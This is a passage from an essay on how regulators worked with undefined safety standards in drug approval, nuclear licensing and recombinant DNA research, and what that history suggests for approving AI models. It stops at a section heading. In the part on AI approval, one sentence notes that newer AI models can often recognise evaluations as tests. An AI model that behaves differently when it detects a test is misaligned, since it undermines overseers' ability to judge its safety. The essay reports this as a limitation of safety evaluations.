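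The Act did not define "safe" or require tests for birth defects. But it allowed officials to delay a drug by asking for more data, so a reviewer could act on a doubt without proving a particular harm. A precise list of dangers written in 1938 might well have omitted birth defects.

This example involves only one drug and one careful reviewer. The agency had received 13,000 new drug applications by 1962, and under the 60-day rule an inattentive official could let a dangerous drug through by doing nothing.

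The Act also did little about drugs that companies were still testing. Thalidomide's American sponsor had sent samples to thousands of doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. Junod reports that more than a dozen affected babies were probably born in the United States as a result. In 1938, Congress had authorized the FDA to make rules for experimental drugs, but the agency didn't use this authority to regulate clinical trials until the early 1960s.

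### "Adequate and well-controlled"

By then a Senate investigation led by Estes Kefauver had shown how poor most of the evidence was. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled that companies investigated a new drug by having a company doctor hand out samples to local physicians. One would write back that he had tried it on eight patients and "they all got along fine". Much of what companies had filed as science under the 1938 Act therefore looked like the letters in the Banbar case. After thalidomide, Congress passed a stronger law almost at once.

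The 1962 amendments ended the 60-day rule and required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug. Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug did what its label claimed. In American law, that is a fairly low standard. A former FDA chief counsel placed it between a "scintilla and a preponderance", meaning more than a trace of evidence but less than enough to make the claim more likely than not.

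The law was most demanding about the kind of evidence, which had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Congress defined neither "adequate" nor "well-controlled". The wording came from a last-minute compromise. The health department's lawyer understood its significance, remarking that it "gives us all kinds of power", but the industry didn't fully appreciate what it had agreed to.

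A controlled trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, because many people get better without it. Assigning patients at random keeps doctors from giving the new drug to the healthier ones. The method was still new. Its best-known early example, a British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, was published in 1948, and the researchers could justify random assignment partly because there wasn't enough of the drug for everyone. In 1951 one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

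Many companies therefore had to meet a standard without knowing how. The FDA gave them little help at first, beyond explaining in rejection letters what was wrong with their applications. Its staff worried that they couldn't judge a trial neutrally if they had helped to design it. Junod notes that the FDA also knew less about good trials in the early 1960s than researchers at the Veterans Administration and the National Institutes of Health did.

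Congress had also told the FDA to re-examine every drug it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of experts. The drugs they reviewed included Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, and the fight over it produced the definition Congress had left out.

*The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, describes the dispute over Panalba, a combination of two ingredients that Upjohn had sold with FDA certification since 1957. Upjohn said that 23,000 doctors prescribed it regularly and that patients had received more than 750 million doses. The experts unanimously judged the combination ineffective, and one ingredient often caused rashes and liver trouble. Upjohn responded with 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA found only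 three studies with even partial controls.

On 19 September 1969 the FDA published its final order against Panalba and, on the same day, a general definition of an adequate and well-controlled study. The plan for such a study had to include:

- a clear objective and a summary of the statistical methods
- patients whose diagnosis the investigators had confirmed
- a way of assigning patients to groups without bias
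- steps to show that the groups were comparable in age, sex, length of illness and use of other drugs
- methods of observing and recording the results that kept bias to a minimum
- a control group.

The controls could be patients on an inactive placebo or on a drug already known to work. They could also be past patients, if the disease ran a predictable course, as acute childhood leukaemia then did. When the FDA reissued the rules in May 1970, it also accepted comparisons with untreated patients. Uncontrolled or partially controlled studies didn't count.

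Upjohn objected that it hadn't had enough notice or time. The objection had some merit, since the FDA published the definition on the day it ruled against the drug. But the agency had asked for the company's best evidence in October 1966, almost three years earlier, and Upjohn said a proper study would take about two. The Sixth Circuit sided with the FDA, holding that the agency had correctly explained in its rules what Congress had meant in 1962, and that commercial success and wide use by doctors were not enough on their own.

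The review eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market. By the end of 1971 the FDA had turned down dozens of requests for hearings without granting one, partly because few studies from before 1962 could meet the new rules.

It had taken seven years to define a good study of whether a drug works, and the FDA still had no comparable rule defining "safe".

### The Supreme Court on "safe"

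The U.S. Supreme Court considered the meaning of "safe" in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). Terminally ill cancer patients wanted to buy Laetrile, a substance the FDA had not approved. A lower court had sided with them, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" could not sensibly apply to people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment.

The justices unanimously disagreed. They wrote that almost no drug is free of risk for everyone, so officials generally treat a drug as safe "when the expected therapeutic gain justifies the risk entailed by its use". That test works for dying patients too, because a harmless drug becomes dangerous if a patient takes it instead of a treatment that might have worked, and doctors often can't tell in advance which patients are beyond help. The Court also noted that the law already let patients take experimental drugs in regulated trials.

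The Court cited the FDA official's 1941 statement for this account of safety. Officials had a workable definition within three years of the Act, and the Court confirmed it 38 years later. The definition contains no number and leaves officials to decide how much benefit justifies how much risk. It also depends on the label, because nobody can weigh a drug's benefit without knowing what the drug is for.

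### Whether approval created the knowledge it needed

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, applies this history to AI in its report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski for the view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, lawmakers don't need to wait for a science of AI safety, because a requirement to prove safety would make developers produce one.

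Drug companies seem to produce evidence much more reliably when they can't sell without it. They had little reason to pay for controlled trials while testimonials were enough, and they ran many more once the FDA refused anything else. Robert Temple, who joined the agency in 1972, called most of the older studies "inadequate beyond belief" and said that everyone later came to accept that a trial needs a real hypothesis and a plan of analysis. The record on follow-up studies, which companies run after approval, also supports the claim. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

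But the 1938 Act already required evidence, and for 24 years much of what companies submitted was poor. The requirement led to good trials only after others had worked out what a good trial was. Hill and his colleagues ran the streptomycin trial in Britain to test a scarce drug, and no approval agency required it. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say that drug regulation depended heavily on advances in pharmacology, statistics and the study of clinical trials, and that the FDA took much of its approach to testing in phases from cancer researchers.

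A controlled trial also shows whether a drug works, not how it works. Regulators could approve many drugs without knowing how they worked because trials were a reliable way to find out whether they did. The history therefore supports a narrower claim than the one the AI Now Institute makes. It shows that approval rules can make an industry adopt a testing method that scientists have already invented, and then pay to improve it.

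Requiring evidence had drawbacks, including delays for sick people. If Panalba had been a good drug, patients would have waited two years for the study that proved it. By the mid-1970s, critics were complaining of a "drug lag". In the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients who expected to die before a trial ended demanded access to drugs in the earliest stages of testing. The FDA refused to open trials to anyone who wanted to join, arguing that looser trials were less likely to give answers. It did let some patients take unapproved drugs outside trials, and in 1992 it gained explicit authority to approve drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, a proxy such as an immune-cell count that researchers can measure sooner than survival.

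The harm from delaying good drugs is easy to underrate because most of the people who would have lived with earlier access can't be identified, unlike patients harmed by a bad drug. AI developers would likewise complain that an approval rule did harm by delaying useful systems, and they would sometimes be right.

### An FDA for AI

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI in October 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026), Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes a lot of work and about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much.

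Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. Carpenter has written a long history of the FDA. In their paper, he and Ezell examine which features of the drug industry make approval possible, several of which are missing from frontier AI.

Drug regulators evaluate a well-defined product. A molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. After an AI model is released, a developer or customer can retrain it or connect it to new tools, which can change what it does. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval, and whether old test results still apply.

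Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Liver damage, for instance, is a common danger, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often it occurs and how serious it is. With frontier AI, experts can describe some harms but can't estimate how likely they are, and there are probably others that nobody has thought of. More testing doesn't necessarily solve this. Regulators ran stress tests in the American housing-finance system before the 2008 crisis, but they didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

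AI risks can also spread more easily than the risks from most medicines. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unapproved model and run copies of it. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring on this point, because European standards were once looser than American ones and later became as strict or stricter. But thalidomide sold in Germany did not harm babies in Ohio, whereas people can use an AI model from almost anywhere.

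The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It agrees that the drug model fits general-purpose models badly, and thinks approval would work better for particular applications. This seems right, and *Rutherford* helps to explain why. An AI system for reading X-rays has something like a drug's label, so a regulator can compare its errors with its benefits. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may make no specific claim about any of them. Approving each application separately would still miss dangers that come from the underlying model, such as help with biological weapons.

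Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for frontier AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports. But they acknowledge that the drug laws improved after disasters that killed or injured hundreds or thousands of people, and that the worst AI disasters might leave a country unable to learn from them.

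Supporters of a modified regime want to start sooner. *Certified Safe* borrows most of its design from how the United States certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model above a compute threshold would first need permission, which would depend partly on the developer's security against theft. During training, the regulator would write safety requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The regulator would allow release only if the finished model passed, and would set conditions on its use.

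This plan answers some of the objections. Requiring permission before training deals with theft and with harm during development, the stage at which the 1938 Act missed the thalidomide samples. Writing the requirements model by model would also spare Congress from defining safety for all models in advance. The compute threshold is a weaker part of the plan, because better methods let small models catch up with large ones. *Certified Safe* itself mentions that a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed a 2021 model with 280 billion two years later.

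The proposal is least convincing in how it handles deep uncertainty about harms. It admits that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of requirements, and that developers would struggle to design experiments showing that each one is met. The FDA could leave "safe" undefined in 1938 because its reviewers had toxicity tests from the start. An AI regulator would have evaluations, which newer models can often recognise as tests.

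An AI law modelled on the 1938 drug law instead of the 1962 amendments would demand less of those evaluations. Developers would submit their test results, and the regulator would have a fixed time to object or ask for more. It could object because of a failed test, which is better evidence of danger than a pass is of safety. The drawback is that a missed deadline would count as permission, as it did at the FDA until 1962. Inspectors could collect bottles of elixir, but a regulator could not collect every copy of a published model.

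## Nuclear licensing and the phrase "adequate protection"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies in the United States to own nuclear reactors if the government licensed them. Before issuing a licence, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to find that the plant would provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that Congress didn't define the phrase and left the AEC to decide what it meant in practice. The NRC took over licensing from the AEC in 1975 under the same standard.

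Drug reviewers in 1938 could at least ask for animal tests. AEC engineers knew what high doses of radiation did to people, but they had very little experience with power reactors, and they couldn't wreck a full-sized one to see how far the radioactive material would travel. The AEC was also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the utilities could settle the open questions before they applied to operate. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice Douglas, dissenting, called the AEC's reading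 of the Act "light-hearted". In October 1966 a loose piece of metal in the reactor blocked coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

The ruling let companies build a plant before proving it was safe. This is a reasonable way to handle a new technology if the regulator is willing to refuse the second licence, but refusing becomes harder once the plant is built.

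### Distance, containment and the maximum credible accident

In a 1956 letter to Congress, the AEC explained that public safety depended on recognising possible accidents, making them acceptably unlikely, and protecting people if one happened. Its engineers could not calculate how likely an accident was, so they relied heavily on containment buildings and distance from towns.

A 1950 rule of thumb from an AEC committee set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor:

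R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so R is about 17 miles and the zone would cover more than 900 square miles. Utilities wanted to build closer to their customers, so they offered to put the reactor inside a strong, nearly airtight building instead.

To decide how much distance such a building could replace, the AEC used the maximum credible accident, meaning the worst accident that its engineers thought could realistically happen. For a water-cooled reactor, they usually pictured a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Under the siting rule of 1962 and the guidance that went with it, an applicant worked through roughly these steps:

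1. Assume that the core melts and releases all of its radioactive noble gases, half of its iodine and 1% of its solid fission products into the containment building.
2. Assume that the building stays intact and leaks slowly, for example at 0.1% of its contents a day.
3. Calculate the dose to someone who stands at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for the first two hours.
4. Make the exclusion area large enough to keep that dose to 25 rem for the whole body and 300 rem for the thyroid.

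A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. The AEC used the 25 rem figure to compare one site with another, and didn't consider it an acceptable dose for the public.

The calculation used a cautious estimate of how much radioactive material would escape from the core, but it was based on the assumption that the containment building would hold. In the mid-1960s, as companies proposed much larger reactors, engineers realised that a molten core might break through the containment, so a single accident could destroy both the first barrier and the last. The AEC responded by demanding better emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

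Engineers call the use of several barriers defence in depth. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the coolant, and the containment building surrounds them. Defence in depth was the best of the early substitutes for a definition of safety, because a strong building can hold back radioactive gas even if nobody foresaw what would release it. But nobody could say how much protection the barriers gave in total, or whether it was enough. AI developers have no comparable barriers once they have published a model.

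### The Reactor Safety Study

Experts proposed numerical limits on risk before they had a method for checking them. In 1973 AEC staff suggested that a serious accident, meaning any that exceeded the radiation doses used to judge reactor sites, should happen less than once per million years of a reactor's operation. Three years later the Advisory Committee proposed a much looser standard, which applied the same one-in-a-million limit to an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

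The Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, introduced probabilistic risk assessment in October 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, used the method to study two plants. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each failure and combine these probabilities.

Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails after one break in 100, and containment fails in one meltdown in 10. The chance of a large release is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million a year. But if whatever breaks the pipe always disables the emergency pumps too, the chance is one in 10,000 a year, which is 100 times higher. When Rasmussen's team didn't know how closely two failures were linked, it often guessed by taking the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is one in 100,000.

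The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It also found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had spent years on.

The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. The group also found that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its results, and couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of risk as reliable.

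That March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and people nearby received very small doses of radiation. WASH-1400 had ranked this kind of accident as a greater danger than a large pipe break. The study was therefore more useful for comparing dangers than for estimating the total risk, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define "adequate" by a total risk figure.

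Two official inquiries into the accident told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted plants to be. In 1980 the Advisory Committee published trial goals, which compared nuclear power with coal. It cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large reactor. For the same amount of electricity, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant and a goal of fewer than two.

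### The 1986 safety goals in numbers

The NRC adopted its final safety goals in August 1986. The two qualitative goals are that a plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people living nearby, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives accompany them. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident shouldn't exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant shouldn't exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

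The NRC's usual figures for the background risks convert these percentages into yearly probabilities:

| Cause of death | Background risk per year | 0.1% of that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

In a population of 100,000 around a plant, cancer would kill about 200 people a year without the plant. The objective allows the plant to add one death every five years. No health survey could find one extra death among a thousand, so the NRC can check the objective only by calculation, using the method whose totals the Lewis group had distrusted.

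The limits set by these percentages also change with the other risks people face. Accidental deaths in the United States rose from about 95,000 in 1986 to about 223,000 in 2023, largely because of drug overdoses. The annual risk per person rose from about 4 in 10,000 to nearly 7 in 10,000. Recalculating the limit from the 2023 figures would let a reactor pose about two-thirds more risk of prompt death than in 1986.

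Engineers found it easier to work with the probability of core damage, because they could estimate it without modelling the weather and the local population. Under a 1983 trial version of the goals, the chance of a large core melt was normally supposed to be less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Commission left this figure out of the final policy, but the Advisory Committee kept recommending it, and NRC staff came to use it as a working benchmark.

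If a plant has a core damage accident once in 10,000 years on average, it meets the cancer objective as long as each accident gives the average neighbour no more than a one in 50 chance of fatal cancer (1/500,000 ÷ 1/10,000). The corresponding limit for prompt death within a mile is one in 200. So a plant that just met the core damage figure could satisfy both health objectives, provided its containment and evacuation plans worked reasonably well. A fleet of 100 such plants would have about one core damage accident a century.

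The 1986 policy also proposed, for further study, that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per reactor-year. In 1987 the Advisory Committee recommended that containment should prevent a large release in more than nine out of 10 core melts. If a core melts once in 10,000 reactor-years, that allows a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the 1986 guideline. NRC staff then spent several years trying to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993.

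### Adequate protection and cost

In 1985 the NRC issued a rule on backfits, safety changes it orders at plants it has already licensed. The rule required a backfit to bring a substantial increase in protection that justified its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, argued that Congress had told the NRC to protect the public whatever the cost.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read the Act as setting two levels of safety. The NRC must ensure adequate protection at every plant, and it may not consider cost when it decides what that requires. It may also require more safety than that, and it may consider cost when it does. The court struck down the backfit rule because the rule blurred the two levels. But the judges accepted that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk.

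The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 so that the cost test no longer applied to anything needed for adequate protection. UCS sued again, complaining that the new rule still didn't define the phrase. In 1989 the court upheld the rule, leaving the phrase undefined and allowing the NRC to decide case by case what was adequate. If a new pump is necessary for adequate protection, the owner must install it at any price, but if it goes even slightly beyond that, the NRC has to show that it is worth the money.

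### Whether the safety goals defined the phrase

The 1986 numbers did not define "adequate protection". According to the NRC history, the goals in the policy did not replace the regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. The Commission also declined to treat 0.1% as the boundary of its first goal, because a larger risk would not necessarily be "significant".

The Advisory Committee wanted the core damage figure to apply to "all but a few existing plants". It therefore accepted that some licensed plants might miss the figure, although the law required every plant to provide adequate protection. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to judge regulations in general, and to keep deciding plant by plant whether protection was adequate.

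Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a memo from the NRC's executive director for operations, notes that the safety goal policy was not a regulation but shaped the guidelines for analysing backfits. Staff can drop a proposed change without a full study if it would reduce the chance of core damage by too little. Adequate protection, which still has no numerical definition, is the minimum that a plant must meet, and the numerical goals help the NRC decide when to stop asking for more.

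The NRC came close to changing this while drafting Part 53, its new licensing rule for advanced reactors. In 2023, staff proposed writing the two health objectives into the regulation, which would have made them legally binding. In March 2024, the commissioners told staff to remove the objectives and let each applicant propose its own measures of risk for the NRC to accept.

### Too much discretion, or too much cost

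One complaint is that the open phrase gives the regulator too much power. In 1968 the same appeals court called the Act "virtually unique in the degree to which broad responsibility is reposed" in the agency. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC ordered American plants to buy portable pumps and generators, and skipped the cost test by declaring them necessary for adequate protection. In January 2019 it voted three to two to drop a requirement that plants protect this equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes. The majority didn't think adequate protection required it. The law sets no numerical limit that the two dissenters could have accused the majority of violating.

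One argument for the open phrase is that Congress couldn't have written a good numerical limit in 1954. A limit based on the 1950 distance formula would have ruled out most sites, and one based on the maximum credible accident would have missed the kind of failure that occurred at Three Mile Island. The open phrase let the NRC add requirements after both accidents without waiting for a new statute. This is a strong argument for leaving the phrase open in 1954, but it is weaker for 1986, when the NRC had numbers and chose to keep them out of licensing.

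Industry has the opposite complaint, that costs can only go up. The NRC sets fixed dose limits and also requires operators to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Jack Devanney, in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), argues that if engineers find a way to build plants more cheaply, the savings make further protection "reasonable", so regulators can require operators to spend the savings on it. According to Power Magazine, NRC officials now also say that ALARA has led to excessive caution and open-ended demands at very low doses.

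This is partly true, but the statutory phrase is only one cause. ALARA comes from the NRC's own rules and allows operators to consider cost, and since 1988 most backfits have had to pass a cost test. Regulation also doesn't explain all of the expense. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and they opened about seven years late at more than twice the original budget, mostly because of construction problems.

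### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

President Trump adopted the industry's complaint in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), an executive order he signed on 23 May. It criticises the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the downsides of doing so. It notes that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months of receiving them.

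The order also claimed that the linear no-threshold model, on which the radiation rules are based, lacks a "sound scientific basis". Under this model, every dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, and twice the dose carries twice the risk. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that cancers caused by low doses of radiation are hard to tell from all the others, so researchers can't easily settle the matter.

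The NRC kept the model in its proposed rule of July 2026. It called the model "the most appropriate" basis for radiation protection and found no alternative that was ready to use, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). The agency proposed to drop ALARA instead, saying that operators had come to read it as "as low as possible". The yearly limit for workers would stay at 5 rem. Employers would have to provide radiation training above 0.1 rem and monitor individual workers above 0.5 rem, but they could refuse extra protection that cost too much. The NRC gave $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold.

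Suppose a new shield would save each of 10 workers 0.2 rem a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, the 2 person-rem saved each year are worth $10,400, so an employer could decline the shield if it cost $20,000 a year. The NRC originally derived the $5,200 by multiplying $9 million, its value for preventing one death, by 0.00058, its estimate of the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer. Applying that estimate to 0.2 rem assumes that risk is proportional to dose, so the replacement for ALARA depends on the model that the President rejected.

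According to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". UCS replied that there was no technical or practical reason for the change. Both could be right, since a fixed limit is easier to follow than an instruction to do whatever is reasonable, but if the model is correct, a worker whose dose rises from 1 rem to 4 has four times the added risk of cancer while still within the limit.

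The order's deadline passed on 23 November 2026 with the radiation rule still a proposal. As of September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks the NRC's published plans, listed 17 February 2027 for the final radiation rule and 26 February for a broader overhaul of reactor licensing. In October 2026 the NRC finalised what *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Applicants can now use test data from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors, but must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

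Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, but its origins predate the order, as Congress asked for a new framework in 2019. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the existing rules were largely tailored to big water-cooled reactors, while many new designs use other coolants or are much smaller. A rule about the largest water pipe, for example, is little help with a reactor that has no water in its core. Part 53 relies more on analysing the risks of each design and less on prescribing its equipment. Companies can still choose the older routes.

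None of this changes the Act. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reports that the NRC maintains its radiation proposal would still give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The President's order requires the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, while the 1987 ruling forbids it to sacrifice adequate protection to save money. The NRC can comply with both by treating fewer measures as necessary for adequate protection. Because the Act doesn't define the term, opponents would find it hard to prove in court that the NRC had required too little.

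## Recombinant DNA rules for a hazard nobody had observed

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with DNA because they worried the experiments might cause diseases that nobody had caught before. By contrast, boilers and medicines had killed people before governments regulated them, and nuclear engineers knew what high doses of radiation do to the body.

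Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from two or more sources. They cut it with enzymes, attach a piece from one organism to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy), and put the result into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign piece each time it divides, so a researcher can grow billions of copies of one gene overnight. Sometimes the bacterium also makes the gene's product, such as insulin.

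*Biochemical Method for Inserting New Genetic Information into DNA* (Jackson, Symons and Berg, 1972) described an early recombinant DNA molecule. It combined SV40, a monkey virus, with genes from the bacterium *E. coli* and from a virus that attacks bacteria. Paul Berg then planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* reports that colleagues led by Robert Pollack objected. SV40 causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped, they might carry the tumour genes into people and settle there. Berg dropped the experiment.

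### The pause and the Asilomar conference

Berg was the lead signatory of the 1974 letter, which asked researchers to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the moratorium as voluntary and widely accepted.

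The signatories also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, provided that containment matched each experiment's estimated risk, but they wanted to hold back a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out these conclusions that May.

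Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological. The geneticist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment at the meeting. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, a precaution that would still work if someone dropped a flask.

### Choosing a containment level

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, wrote that an NIH committee worked intensively on them for a year and a half. NIH (1976) released them on 23 June and applied them the same day to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that the Asilomar recommendations would have permitted research under less strict conditions than the NIH guidelines did.

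The guidelines defined four physical levels and three biological ones:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access, warning signs and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and low air pressure so that air flows into the room |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, showers and treated waste |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, already poor at living in the gut |
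| EK2 | A weakened strain in which at most one cell in 100 million could keep the cloned DNA going outside laboratory conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals |

A spilled millilitre of dense bacterial culture contains about a billion cells. With an EK2 strain, no more than about ten of them should be able to preserve the foreign DNA.

Suppose a researcher in 1976 wanted to cut up all the DNA from a human liver and clone the pieces at random, to look for a useful gene. The researcher would find the right level like this:

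1. Check the list of forbidden experiments, which included cloning genes for powerful toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms. Human liver DNA is not on it.
2. Look up the source. DNA from adult primates, including humans, needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Mouse DNA needed only P3 with EK2.
3. Adjust for the tissue. DNA from a primate embryo needed P3 with EK2, because an embryo has had less chance to pick up viruses.
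4. Adjust for purity. If at least 99% of the sample was the desired gene, and the gene was harmless, the researcher could go down one step on either scale.

The committee based its containment requirements on the argument that DNA from a close relative of humans is more likely to contain a virus or gene that works in humans. That was plausible, but nobody had measured it, and nobody had data showing that P4 with EK2 was as safe as P3 with EK3.

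The table was still useful because a researcher could work out the required level before starting, and a colleague with the same facts would usually get the same answer. It also let most research continue, which gave biologists a chance to find out whether the committee had guessed right.

### Testing the fear on mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, designed the best-known test. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in young hamsters but isn't known to harm people. It also infects mice very easily, which made them good animals for testing whether a gut bacterium could deliver a tumour virus.

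Their team put the virus's complete DNA into a weakened EK2 strain of *E. coli*. The guidelines required P4 for this, so the researchers worked in a high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a former centre of germ-warfare research. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected others with them, then checked the animals' blood for antibodies that would reveal an infection. They injected other mice with the recombinant DNA alone.

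The team published the results in March 1979. None of the mice that received the live bacteria became infected. Purified plasmids with one copy of the viral DNA didn't infect mice either, but the same viral DNA did once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid. This control ruled out the possibility that cloning had damaged the virus. The one worrying result was that plasmids with two copies of the viral DNA end to end could infect mice when injected, probably because a mouse cell can cut one complete virus out of a double copy.

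*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) provided a baseline for these results. Injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the virus itself, though a billionth of a gram or less could still infect them. Mice that ate millionths of a gram, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected. So even if bacteria burst in the gut and released their viral DNA, it would probably have very little effect.

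Two years earlier, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues had found that a plant virus cloned in bacteria did not infect test plants (*Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, 1977).

But cloned polyoma DNA could still do damage if it got into a cell. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, plasmids with the whole viral genome efficiently transformed rat cells in a dish, making them grow like cancer cells. The bacteria, however, were very inefficient at getting the DNA into cells.

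Later in 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that the experiments had not covered all the risks. They had a point, since the mouse tests involved one virus and a deliberately weakened bacterium. A hardier strain might have been more dangerous, and a toxin gene works differently from a virus. The tests were strong evidence against the particular fear that had stopped Berg, but weaker evidence about other risks.

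### How NIH relaxed the rules

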